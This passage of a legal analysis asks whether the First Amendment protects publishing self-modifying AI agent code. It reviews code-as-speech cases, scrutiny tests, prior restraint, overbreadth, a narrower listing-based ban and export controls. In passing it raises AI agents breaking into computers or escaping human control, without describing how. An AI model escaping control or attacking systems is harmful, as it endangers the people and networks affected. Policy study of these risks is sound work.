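Even a clearly worded ban on publishing self-modifying agent code might restrict speech. American courts first ask whether the activity is covered, meaning whether it counts as speech at all. They ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it only if it is covered. If publishing the code isn't covered, a state can ban it about as easily as it can ban a type of firework.

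The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment covers computer code. Several federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have ruled on it, but each circuit's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its own area. For about 25 years, most of these rulings favoured programmers. In February 2026, the Third Circuit made it harder to show that code is covered.

### Bernstein and the encryption rules

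Daniel Bernstein, the doctoral student whom EFF represented, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle at the University of California, Berkeley. It used a hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, to encrypt messages that the recipient could still decode. American export law then treated encryption software as a weapon. According to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, he wanted to publish the algorithm, a paper explaining it and the source code, and to discuss them at conferences and in classrooms. The rules required him to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. "Export" included disclosing the algorithm to a foreign person (Silva 2026, *Expressive Software Development*), so a lecture could count. The State Department refused permission for both the code and the paper.

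Bernstein sued, and the government argued that source code was conduct because its purpose was to make a computer encrypt things, not to convey a message. In 1996 the trial court rejected this, finding no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. It also thought that object code, the version a compiler produces for the machine, was a language that the First Amendment covered.

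In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. The majority held that source code is meant for people to read as well as for computers to process. Cryptographers used it to state their hypotheses exactly, test them and review one another's work. The majority gave no opinion on object code. It struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because the rule gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as prompt decisions. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

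The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government changed its regulations before the rehearing could take place, and a court eventually dismissed the case as moot, according to Silva. Rozenshtein describes the outcome as a settlement that let Bernstein post his work. On either account, the Ninth Circuit never issued a final ruling on whether code is speech.

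*Bernstein* is therefore much weaker authority than its reputation suggests. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, even in the western states where the Ninth Circuit sits, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Even if the opinion had survived, its holding would have covered only encryption source code as cryptographers used it, which is much narrower than code in general. Rozenshtein thinks the case shows only that something can be speech even though it is code. Other judges have still borrowed *Bernstein*'s reasoning.

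### Junger, Vartuli and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The trial judge ruled in 1998 that exporting source code was conduct that only occasionally communicated something. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They said a program's practical function matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

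*Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Under its reasoning, the First Amendment covers practically any scaffold published as source code, even if nobody reads it.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that everything is an expressive way to exchange information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, for example, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech. A scaffold's author could reply that people designed programming languages partly so that others could read them, which isn't true of padlocks. Kerr's objection is still a good one against *Junger*, because the Sixth Circuit relied heavily on what code can teach about programming and paid little attention to how people use it.

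The Second Circuit gave more weight to how software was used in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). Vartuli's company sold a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company's advertising encouraged them to follow the signals without judging for themselves. The commission said the company had to register as a trading adviser, and the company argued that this amounted to requiring a licence to speak. The court rejected this argument because the program, as sold, was meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". It distinguished this from distributing software to convey information or opinions.

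*Vartuli* is a difficult precedent for publishers of autonomous agents because Recurrence customers had to place the trades themselves, while someone who starts an agent doesn't have to carry out its decisions. But the case concerned a product sold to people who would follow its instructions, and many people download a scaffold to study or change it.

The following year, the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted on his website the source code and object code for a program that removed the encryption film studios used to prevent DVD copying. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for getting around copy protection.

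Under the Second Circuit's approach, a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, while communication with a program's user may be, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. Communication with another programmer is speech, even in object code, because some programmers can understand it. The court therefore agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covered the program, but it upheld the ban as a restriction on what the program could do. It didn't think the program was more expressive because a person had to click a mouse to start it.

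In 2022, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote in *Green v. Department of Justice* that every other circuit to address the issue had agreed that writing and sharing code is speech. The government had conceded the point, so the judges didn't have to examine it closely.

### The New Jersey gun-file law

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company had earlier fought the federal government over these files, but the two sides settled before any court finally resolved the free-speech question, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal.

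In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing the files for state residents to use. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November, the state legislature made it a crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital designs, code or instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The offense is a second-degree crime, normally punishable by five to ten years in prison. "Distribute" includes displaying, sharing, advertising and making available online, even for free. Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that a host in another state or country could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloaded a file.

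A state could write a similar law about code that "may be used" to make an AI agent modify itself. Defense Distributed argued that this phrase was too vague in the gun law, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the law covers only digital models that can program a printer to make a gun. The phrase would be less precise in a law on agents, since a scaffold's abilities vary with the AI model it runs on.

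On 12 February 2026, the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* unanimously accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts can't assume it does (Krause, 2026). It does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The person claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas.

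Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. She reasoned that composing or playing music is always expressive, and that a written score, unlike code, can't carry out a practical task by itself. She borrowed Kerr's example of a bank robbery, which would be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but that doesn't make it speech. If all code were speech, laws against distributing viruses and ransomware would be in doubt too. She also relied on cases about navigation charts. An earlier court had treated a book about mushrooms as expression, but had compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a tool that pilots rely on.

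Defense Distributed argued that its files were at least information, and cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court described creating and sharing information as speech. Krause answered that this remark was not part of the holding. The Court had struck down a restriction on selling data about doctors' prescriptions because the state was trying to suppress marketing it disliked.

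The opinion lists what a court should consider in deciding whether code is covered:

1. The technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it in context, including exactly how its writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through it and with whom, for example a programmer with another person, or a person with a machine.
4. What the code is for, which may be performing a function, expressing an idea or both.
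5. What the code communicates, if anything.

The judges didn't say how much weight each factor has or how much expression is enough. They also didn't apply the factors in any detail, because the company's complaint included too little information. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't explain which files the law banned, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. For example, some of the "files concerning" the Liberator might have been about the pistol's history, which the law doesn't restrict. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, but it declined.

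The Third Circuit therefore left open the possibility that gun files are speech, and a better-drafted complaint about the same files might still succeed. Both sides of the gun debate have described the ruling more broadly. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights website, reports that the court found pure code unprotected because it is not expressive. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* comes from a gun-control group whose support fund backed New Jersey in the case. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges consider it.

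Two weeks after the ruling, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a federal trial court in Florida called the Third Circuit's approach persuasive and adopted its five-factor test. The court refused temporary relief because the filings didn't contain enough facts to apply the test.

### Applying the factors to agent code

Agent code might be a research team's repository, with comments that explain each part to human readers and that the computer ignores. It might also be a short script with no explanation beyond a download link, or code that an AI model wrote while improving its own scaffold and that no human has read.

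| Factor | Commented research repository | Bare script for download | Unread AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code with explanations | Source code without explanations | Usually source code that a programmer could read |
| Use | Researchers inspect it and repeat the experiment | Most users run it without opening it | The agent runs it, tests it and rewrites it |
| Speaker and audience | Researchers to other researchers | The author mostly to users' computers | A model to a computer |
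| Purpose | To explain a method and carry it out | To make an agent work | To raise a test score |
| What it communicates | The method and the reasons for it | The method, if anyone looks | Nothing yet to any person |

A court would probably find that the First Amendment covers the research repository. The researchers are publishing a paper and letting other specialists check the program, as Bernstein wanted to do. But the Third Circuit looks at the particular use that a law restricts, so the result could differ within one repository. For example, a ban on ready-to-run installers might not restrict the part that explains the research.

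The bare script is much harder to classify. *Junger* would cover it as source code, and *Corley* probably would too, at least as a communication between programmers. In the Third Circuit, the author would need to show that the script expresses something, and "download and run" is poor evidence of that. But only *purely* functional code is clearly outside the First Amendment, and a few programmers may have downloaded the script to learn how it works. The opinion doesn't settle whether they would be enough.

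The author could also add comments and a README in an afternoon. If that were enough for coverage, the Third Circuit's test would exclude very little agent code. Otherwise, judges would have to decide whether the explanations were sincere or whether anybody read them. The test's emphasis on actual use suggests a court would at least look for readers, such as people who discussed the design or proposed changes.

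Code that no human has read has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection while the agent's loop is running. A model writes it, a computer executes it, and under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are never speech. The claim is stronger if the owner later posts the code to show what the agent produced, because people can then learn from it and a human chose to publish it, even if without reading it.

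Justice Amy Coney Barrett touched on this problem in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. She wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out a person's expressive choice, but asked whether anyone has made such a choice when a platform's owners let an AI model decide which posts are hateful. An owner who tells an agent only to "get a higher score" has chosen a goal but little about the code. Much published agent software falls between these cases, since a person may direct an AI coding agent closely but read only some of what it writes.

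Plain-English instructions make these factors harder to apply. The page that tells autoresearch's agent how to proceed is ordinary prose, which would normally count as speech, but Karpathy wrote it to make a machine act. *Corley* excludes communication with a computer, but the judges in 2001 were thinking of programming commands that set off circuits, not English that a person and a model can both follow. A state that banned such instructions would struggle to show that they were purely functional, because people read them to learn how to run their own experiments. A machine-written prompt buried in a settings file would look more like an ordinary component.

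### Competing theories of coverage

Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, defended a broad view of code as speech in 2000. He argued that programming languages have communities of speakers, as natural languages do, and that programmers judge their work partly by its beauty and elegance. This describes much of open-source culture, but it doesn't explain why a program should be covered when its users neither know the language nor care how the program looks.

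Robert Post, a law professor, proposed in the same year that courts ask whether publishing the code forms part of public debate. He would not extend First Amendment coverage to code that goes straight to a user's computer, so a scaffold that researchers post and argue about would be covered, but the same file might not be if a company silently installed it for a customer. The Third Circuit drew on Post's work about navigation charts, and the court's attention to speaker, audience and use is close to his approach. His theory handles agent code fairly well, though a programmer with a small audience might struggle to prove there was any debate.

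Rozenshtein thinks model weights generally aren't speech, and he places code on a spectrum. In his view, the First Amendment covers source code when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and the claim to coverage weakens as sharing the code becomes less like ordinary communication. If a self-modifying system retrains its own model, he would therefore generally treat the new weights as not covered, even if the scaffold that produced them is covered.

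He accepts two exceptions for weights that could also apply to scaffolds. Restricting distribution might violate the rights of users who need the software to express themselves, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. Someone might also distribute a file to make a political point, such as protesting AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he expects the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

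Silva argues that the debate rests on an outdated picture of programming. In cases such as *Bernstein*, courts pictured a person typing out ideas in code, but most developers now assemble applications from libraries, which are packages of other people's code that they often can't read because it arrives in compiled form. Silva suggests that the expression may lie in choosing which libraries to include. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. If that reasoning extends to software, developers who select and arrange libraries might be expressing themselves too.

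The theory mainly concerns laws that tell developers what to put into their software. Suppose a state let people publish agent scaffolds only if they included an approved module that stops the agent until a person confirms each change. An author could object that the state was forcing them, as an editor, to carry somebody else's speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court sided with a website designer who did not want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. Silva reads the decision as forbidding compelled speech however important the government's reason. On that reading, a safety requirement might be harder to defend than an outright ban.

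No court has gone that far, and the cases Silva relies on involved facts quite different from software development. Colorado had agreed in *303 Creative* that the websites were expressive. In *Moody* and the older cases, the editors chose among things that carried messages themselves, such as posts or groups marching in a parade. A library that sends requests to a web server carries no message of that kind. Silva recognises this difficulty and says courts may ask whether the developer's choice makes a point that other people would understand. A developer who advertises an agent as free of human control might pass that test, while a hobbyist who picked the first library that worked probably wouldn't.

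Silva doesn't argue that this result would be desirable. If choosing code always counted as speech and compelling speech were always unlawful, governments would have little room to regulate software. Silva thinks the Supreme Court might have to relax its rule on compelled speech or demand more proof that an editorial choice is expressive. Either way, a government could still regulate what people do with the software.

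### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear Defense Distributed's case on 10 April 2026. On 10 August, the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked the Supreme Court to hear it (No. 26-184). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) say that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit treats communicative code as speech and considers its function later, while the Third Circuit considers function at the start and asks for further evidence of expression before applying any First Amendment test.

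They argue that the Third Circuit has this backwards. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, and the Supreme Court still analyses them as speech before deciding whether the government may punish them. They add that people with unfamiliar technology may have to explain it as an expert would in their first court papers, before they can gather evidence. This concern is reasonable for a hobbyist without a lawyer, though the author of a short scaffold could usually describe it in a few pages. It is less persuasive from a company that turned down an opportunity to add the missing details.

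The circuits do disagree, since Krause expressly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, but the disagreement may matter less in practice than the petition suggests. Junger was a professor posting source code to teach people about computers, so he would probably satisfy the Third Circuit's factors too. The courts are more likely to reach different results on something like the bare script. Gun files are also an imperfect guide to how courts would treat other software, because a digital model of a pistol part is neither ordinary source code nor object code. The Third Circuit noticed this and left the question open.

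New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Court had scheduled a private discussion of it for 9 October, but on 24 September it asked the state for a response. Edwards explains that a single justice can prompt such a request and that it doesn't mean the Court will take the case. After an extension, New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. That brief is the latest entry on the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), so the justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

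The Supreme Court could also take the case without ruling on code. The lawsuit began in Texas, where a judge transferred the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to that state. The Fifth Circuit later held that the transfer was unlawful, but the New Jersey court refused to send the claims back. The petition's other question is whether the New Jersey court was allowed to refuse. If the Supreme Court answered only that question and returned the case to Texas, the Third Circuit's test might lose its force as precedent without a new test to replace it.

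If the justices adopted *Junger*'s rule, courts nationwide would have to treat readable agent code as speech, and any government that banned its publication would have to justify the ban. If they adopted the Third Circuit's rule, authors would first have to prove that their code expressed something, and some bare scripts would probably get no First Amendment protection. If they declined the case, the Third Circuit's test would remain binding in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and *Junger* in the Sixth Circuit's four states. A maintainer in Ohio would then have a stronger claim than one in New Jersey who published the same file.

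Even if Defense Distributed won completely, New Jersey's law could still be valid, because Blackman and Flores ask the Court only to decide what counts as speech and to let lower courts consider whether the state can justify its restriction. In 2001, Corley won on the question of whether code counts as speech but still had to take the code down.

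## Whether a publication ban would survive constitutional review

Suppose a court accepts that self-modifying agent code is speech, and that Congress has passed this law:

> No person may publish or distribute computer code designed to let an AI agent modify its own code. Anyone who knowingly does so commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

On present evidence, a court would probably strike down a publication ban, but the government's chances depend on which test the court applies. A law that restricts speech because of its topic or message is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than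 necessary.

### Content or function

In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court held that an Arizona town's sign rules were content-based, even though the town took no side in any debate. The town had separate rules for 23 kinds of sign and treated political signs better than signs directing people to religious events. The Court added that a law can also be content-based in a less obvious way, by defining speech by its "function or purpose". The hypothetical ban defines code by what it is designed to do, so a challenger would start by citing that phrase.

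The Court limited the phrase in City of Austin v. Reagan (2022), a case about billboards advertising things located elsewhere. The Court explained that a rule about function is content-based if it merely stands in for a rule about a topic. For example, a rule on signs designed to influence an election is really a rule on political signs. But a rule is not content-based just because officials have to read a sign to classify it.

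Under this approach, the ban looks neutral because an essay explaining how to build a self-modifying agent would stay legal. *Corley* supports this view, since the court treated the DVD law as aimed at the code's function. Mark and Scher (2025) find in *Governing AI R&D* that courts have frequently upheld restrictions on software for this reason. They expect a licensing system for AI models to survive too, if Congress designs it carefully.

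Whether a ban survives review could depend on the government's reasons for it. If Congress wants to stop computers from running the code, it is regulating what the code does, but if it wants to stop people from learning a dangerous method by reading the code, it is regulating what the code communicates, and the law starts to look content-based. MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on the second reason. The definition of "code" could also cause trouble, because if it includes plain-English instructions like those in autoresearch, the ban would cover ordinary explanations.

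The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) helps challengers somewhat. It cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as a contrasting case where the law did regulate speech by function or purpose. That law banned material support for foreign terrorist groups. The government applied it to people who wanted to teach two such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, and whether they broke the law depended on what they taught.

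Challengers gained a stronger precedent in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and argued that counselling was a treatment and therefore conduct rather than speech. The Court ruled 8–1 that calling it treatment made no difference, because Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who sued, only talked to her clients. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the technology trade group NetChoice, concludes that a government can't escape the First Amendment by renaming speech. Companies have already cited the ruling against laws on AI and pricing algorithms, according to Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*.

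Under *Chiles*, a law can avoid strict scrutiny in two ways by treating speech as part of conduct. It may restrict speech that is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops people from burning flags. The first way is unavailable here because the hypothetical law leaves running the code legal, so publication isn't tied to any unlawful act. The government would have to argue that its law is like the fire ban because it forbids a working tool, whatever the author means by it. This argument is stronger for code than it was for counselling, because a counsellor's words work only if the client understands them, while a computer can run a scaffold that nobody has read.

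Some experts who want strict scrutiny for AI laws would not apply it to laws on scaffolds. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that model weights encode a body of speech that people chose and arranged, so laws on their size or distribution should face strict scrutiny. But Paradis would generally treat algorithms as instructions, which courts usually review under intermediate scrutiny. This is nearly the reverse of Rozenshtein's view of code and weights.

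In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues more broadly that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about training data, objectives and guardrails, as well as the public's right to receive what AI produces. Someone who writes an agent's scaffold also decides what the agent may do, so the argument could extend to agent code. It would be more persuasive for a developer whose choices express a view about how AI should behave than for one who just wants an agent to pass more coding tests.

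A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban limited to code that a computer can run. Even if the court found the ban content-based, it might not automatically apply strict scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a law raises a harder question when it is content-based but favours no viewpoint. She noted that the Court has often been less strict when a law creates no real risk that officials are suppressing ideas.

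### Intermediate scrutiny and evidence of danger

The easier test comes largely from United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever a person meant by burning one. Preventing AI agents from breaking into computers or escaping human control would easily count as an important interest, but the government would have more difficulty showing that the ban served this interest without restricting too much speech.

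The TikTok case shows how far judges may defer to Congress on national security. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, or the app would lose the services it needed in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, because China might use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. The Court accepted a reasonable prediction based on substantial evidence, without requiring proof that China had already collected the data, and Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive solution.

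But the government had good evidence for its prediction. Nobody seriously disputed how much data TikTok collected, Chinese law let the state demand that data, and the record described years of Chinese efforts to gather data on Americans. The Court also said a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. A ban on agent code would affect a very large number of authors, most with no connection to a foreign government.

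To defend the ban, the government would need evidence about the effects of publication specifically. The most useful experiment would compare how often the same open-weight models broke into test networks with an ordinary scaffold and with a self-modifying one. Congress would also want to know whether likely attackers could write a similar scaffold themselves, and whether a ban would make such scaffolds noticeably harder to find.

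Existing evidence doesn't link the danger from AI to the publication of self-modifying agent code. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Mendel Gödel Machine improved scores on coding tests, not attacks. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential as the government had with nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face break-in makes the general danger less speculative, but it involved no published self-modifying scaffold.

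The government must also consider milder measures. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances. The Court found the law content-neutral, but the state had not seriously tried less intrusive ways of preventing obstruction. A judge could similarly ask why Congress banned the code without first requiring people to isolate self-improving loops when running them. The government could answer that it can't see what happens on home computers. That difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify also covering BabyAGI, which mostly writes small tools for its user.

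### Strict scrutiny and less restrictive means

The ban would be much less likely to survive under strict scrutiny. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors with studies that linked the games to aggression. The Court wanted proof that the games caused harm and found that the studies showed at best a correlation. Benchmark scores would have a similar weakness as evidence, because they could show that an agent had become better at coding without showing that it would cause an attack.

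The government would also have to show that less restrictive laws wouldn't work. Such laws could punish people who use agents to break into computers, require operators to run self-modifying agents in isolation, or restrict only programs with proven attack abilities. Congress could also require warnings, but the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that even laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may be vulnerable. Courts are more lenient about required factual disclosures in commercial speech, but a hobbyist giving away code may not be engaged in commercial speech.

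A law can also fail constitutional review because it restricts too little to achieve its stated aim. The hypothetical ban would still let an author publish a finished scaffold that a self-improving loop had produced in private. The TikTok ruling confirms that the government doesn't have to solve a whole problem at once, but a judge could reasonably doubt a law that bans publishing the loop while allowing publication of its most capable product.

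*Holder* is the best precedent for the government, because the Supreme Court upheld the ban on supporting terrorists. The Court now says it applied strict scrutiny in that case. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to show that either terrorist group in the case was about to attack the United States. They think the reasoning could help justify restrictions on models that might assist with biological weapons, though some judges may find the risk of losing control over AI too abstract.

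The comparison to *Holder* is weaker for public code. The speakers in that case wanted to work directly with groups the government had already identified as terrorists. The Court stressed that people could still speak independently, and it did not suggest that a ban on independent speech would be lawful, even if that speech helped terrorists. Someone who posts a scaffold for anyone to download is much closer to an independent speaker. Courts would give the government some deference on the national security danger, but probably not enough to uphold a ban on every author.

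### Stopping publication in advance

The hypothetical law punishes people after they publish, so it is not strictly a prior restraint. But supporters of restriction want to act before release, so they would probably ask a judge for an injunction against a particular program or ask Congress to require a licence.

In 1971 the government sought injunctions to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country to justify an injunction. Mark and Scher treat this as the governing test, but only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. In its own short opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the injunctions.

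The government did better, for a time, against the magazine *The Progressive*. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The author, freelance journalist Howard Morland, said the information was already public. Officials replied that parts were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

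In March 1979, the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren, issued an injunction stopping a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He also found that some of the article's central concepts were not already public. Warren based his decision partly on what he called the "disparity of risk", reasoning that wrongly granting the injunction would do repairable damage to press freedom, but wrongly refusing it might lead to nuclear war.

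Judge Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they described events at least three years old and the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened national security. He also relied on a statute that specifically prohibited disclosing nuclear weapons data. He held that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the article.

The injunction made it hard to argue about the case. In June, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny that other published material matched the article. In September another Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his ruling does not bind other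 judges.

Supporters of restriction could borrow Warren's argument about unequal risks. They could add that a person could run a self-improving loop at home but could not build a hydrogen bomb there. But nobody in 1979 doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, and Warren believed that the article contained real secrets. A judge asked to block a new scaffold would have to rely on forecasts of what it could do, and would find similar scaffolds already online. One published letter was enough to defeat the injunction against *The Progressive*, and popular code spreads much faster than that letter did.

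The government also knew about Morland's article only because the magazine had sent it in. A hobbyist can upload code without telling anyone, so officials would usually learn of it too late for an injunction. A licence requirement would solve this problem, but to license speech lawfully, the government generally needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, where officials must justify a refusal. The encryption rules in Bernstein's case lacked these safeguards. Mark and Scher say that a content-neutral system would not need them, though the Supreme Court has required clear standards and court review even for neutral permits to use a park.

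Mark and Scher have in mind a licence for AI models, which relatively few companies produce. OpenClaw alone has tens of thousands of forks. If everyone who published a changed version needed a licence, an agency could hardly decide applications quickly.

### Incitement and speech tied to crime

The government could avoid these tests if the code fell within a recognised exception to free-speech protection. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) observes that fraud, libel and criminal solicitation get no extra protection when an AI system produces them. These exceptions are narrow, though, and the Court is reluctant to add new ones.

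The incitement exception is a poor basis for a publication ban. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the speaker must intend to cause imminent lawless action, and the speech must be likely to cause it. Explaining in a README how to start an agent isn't urging anyone to break the law. Even a malicious author usually publishes for people who may run the code months later or not at all.

The exception for speech integral to crime is more useful. In Giboney v. Empire Storage (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union's picketing because its purpose was to make an ice company enter an illegal agreement. By the same reasoning, a programmer who supplies a self-modifying agent to a gang for a planned break-in has no First Amendment defence. But the speech must be integral to some other unlawful act, so Congress can't bring all publication under the exception just by making publication a crime.

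Publishers of instructions have occasionally lost on similar grounds. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against a publisher after a murderer followed its manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. Nakajima and Karpathy published their projects for people who wanted to experiment, and nothing suggests they intended anyone to commit a crime.

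### Overbreadth

Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can lawfully forbid. A challenger can rely on the law's effects on other people. In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling videos of animal cruelty because its wording also covered ordinary hunting videos.

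The hypothetical ban has the same fault. It would cover an attack tool that rewrites itself to avoid detection, which Congress could probably restrict, but also a textbook with a ten-line example, the code behind a research paper, and a safety researcher's demonstration of how such an agent goes wrong. Someone who published a bug fix for OpenClaw might have to prove that the program wasn't designed to modify itself.

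Judges sometimes save a broad law by reading it narrowly. In United States v. Hansen (2023), the Supreme Court read a ban on encouraging illegal immigration as covering only people who deliberately solicited or assisted a violation, because "encourage" and "induce" had established meanings in criminal law. The phrase "designed to let an AI agent modify its own code" has no established legal meaning, and a court that limited it to dangerous code would be writing a new statute.

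### A narrower ban

Congress would have a better chance with a law like this:

> No person may knowingly distribute to the public a ready-to-run agent program that a federal agency has listed. The agency may list a program only if tests show that it greatly increases the ability of freely available AI models to break into computers. Anyone may challenge a listing in court, where the government must promptly prove its case. This law does not cover papers, explanations, excerpts of code, or transfers to people who test or defend computer systems.

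This version gives the government the evidence that the original lacked and targets what the program does, not what people can learn from it. Researchers could still publish their methods and share complete programs with other security experts. Publishers could also check the list to see which programs they may not publish, though a challenger might call it a prior restraint because it forbids publishing named programs in advance.

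Unlike the original, the new law would not mention self-modification, because a judge would otherwise ask why a self-improving loop was illegal when an equally dangerous hand-written agent was not. The new law would also cover a finished scaffold that had stopped changing, which the original did not.

A ban limited to code that tests show makes models much better at breaking into computers would leave out nearly everything that prompted the proposal. BabyAGI, autoresearch and OpenClaw would stay legal unless tests showed that they had this effect. So would a loop that steadily improved at AI research, even if some experts thought it might escape control. Congress could make the ban even more likely to survive review by requiring proof that the publisher intended to help with a crime, but prosecutors can already charge many such people with aiding the crime.

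The agency would also have to test a program before listing it. If an author published without showing it to the agency first, the initial release would be legal, and others could copy the program before the ban applied.

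## Export controls and publicly available software

American export law already requires a licence before some software leaves the country, but it excludes most software that anyone can freely download, including nearly all published agent code. This limits its value as a starting point for a government that wants to act before release.

### How export law covers software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under a 2018 statute. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that almost everything in the United States, and anything of American origin abroad, starts out subject to the EAR, though this doesn't mean it needs a licence.

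BIS keeps a list that gives each sensitive item a control number. In 5D002, the number for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's number, destination, recipient and intended use. BIS classifies items not on the list as EAR99. Most of these can be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients or weapons programmes.

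Sending software out of the United States over the internet is an export. Showing source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export", but showing them object code does not. Offering software for download abroad is an export too, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has historically not treated it as an export when foreigners use a program on an American server but can't download it. A hobbyist who runs an agent as a web demo, without offering the code for download, may therefore export nothing.

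### The exclusion for published software

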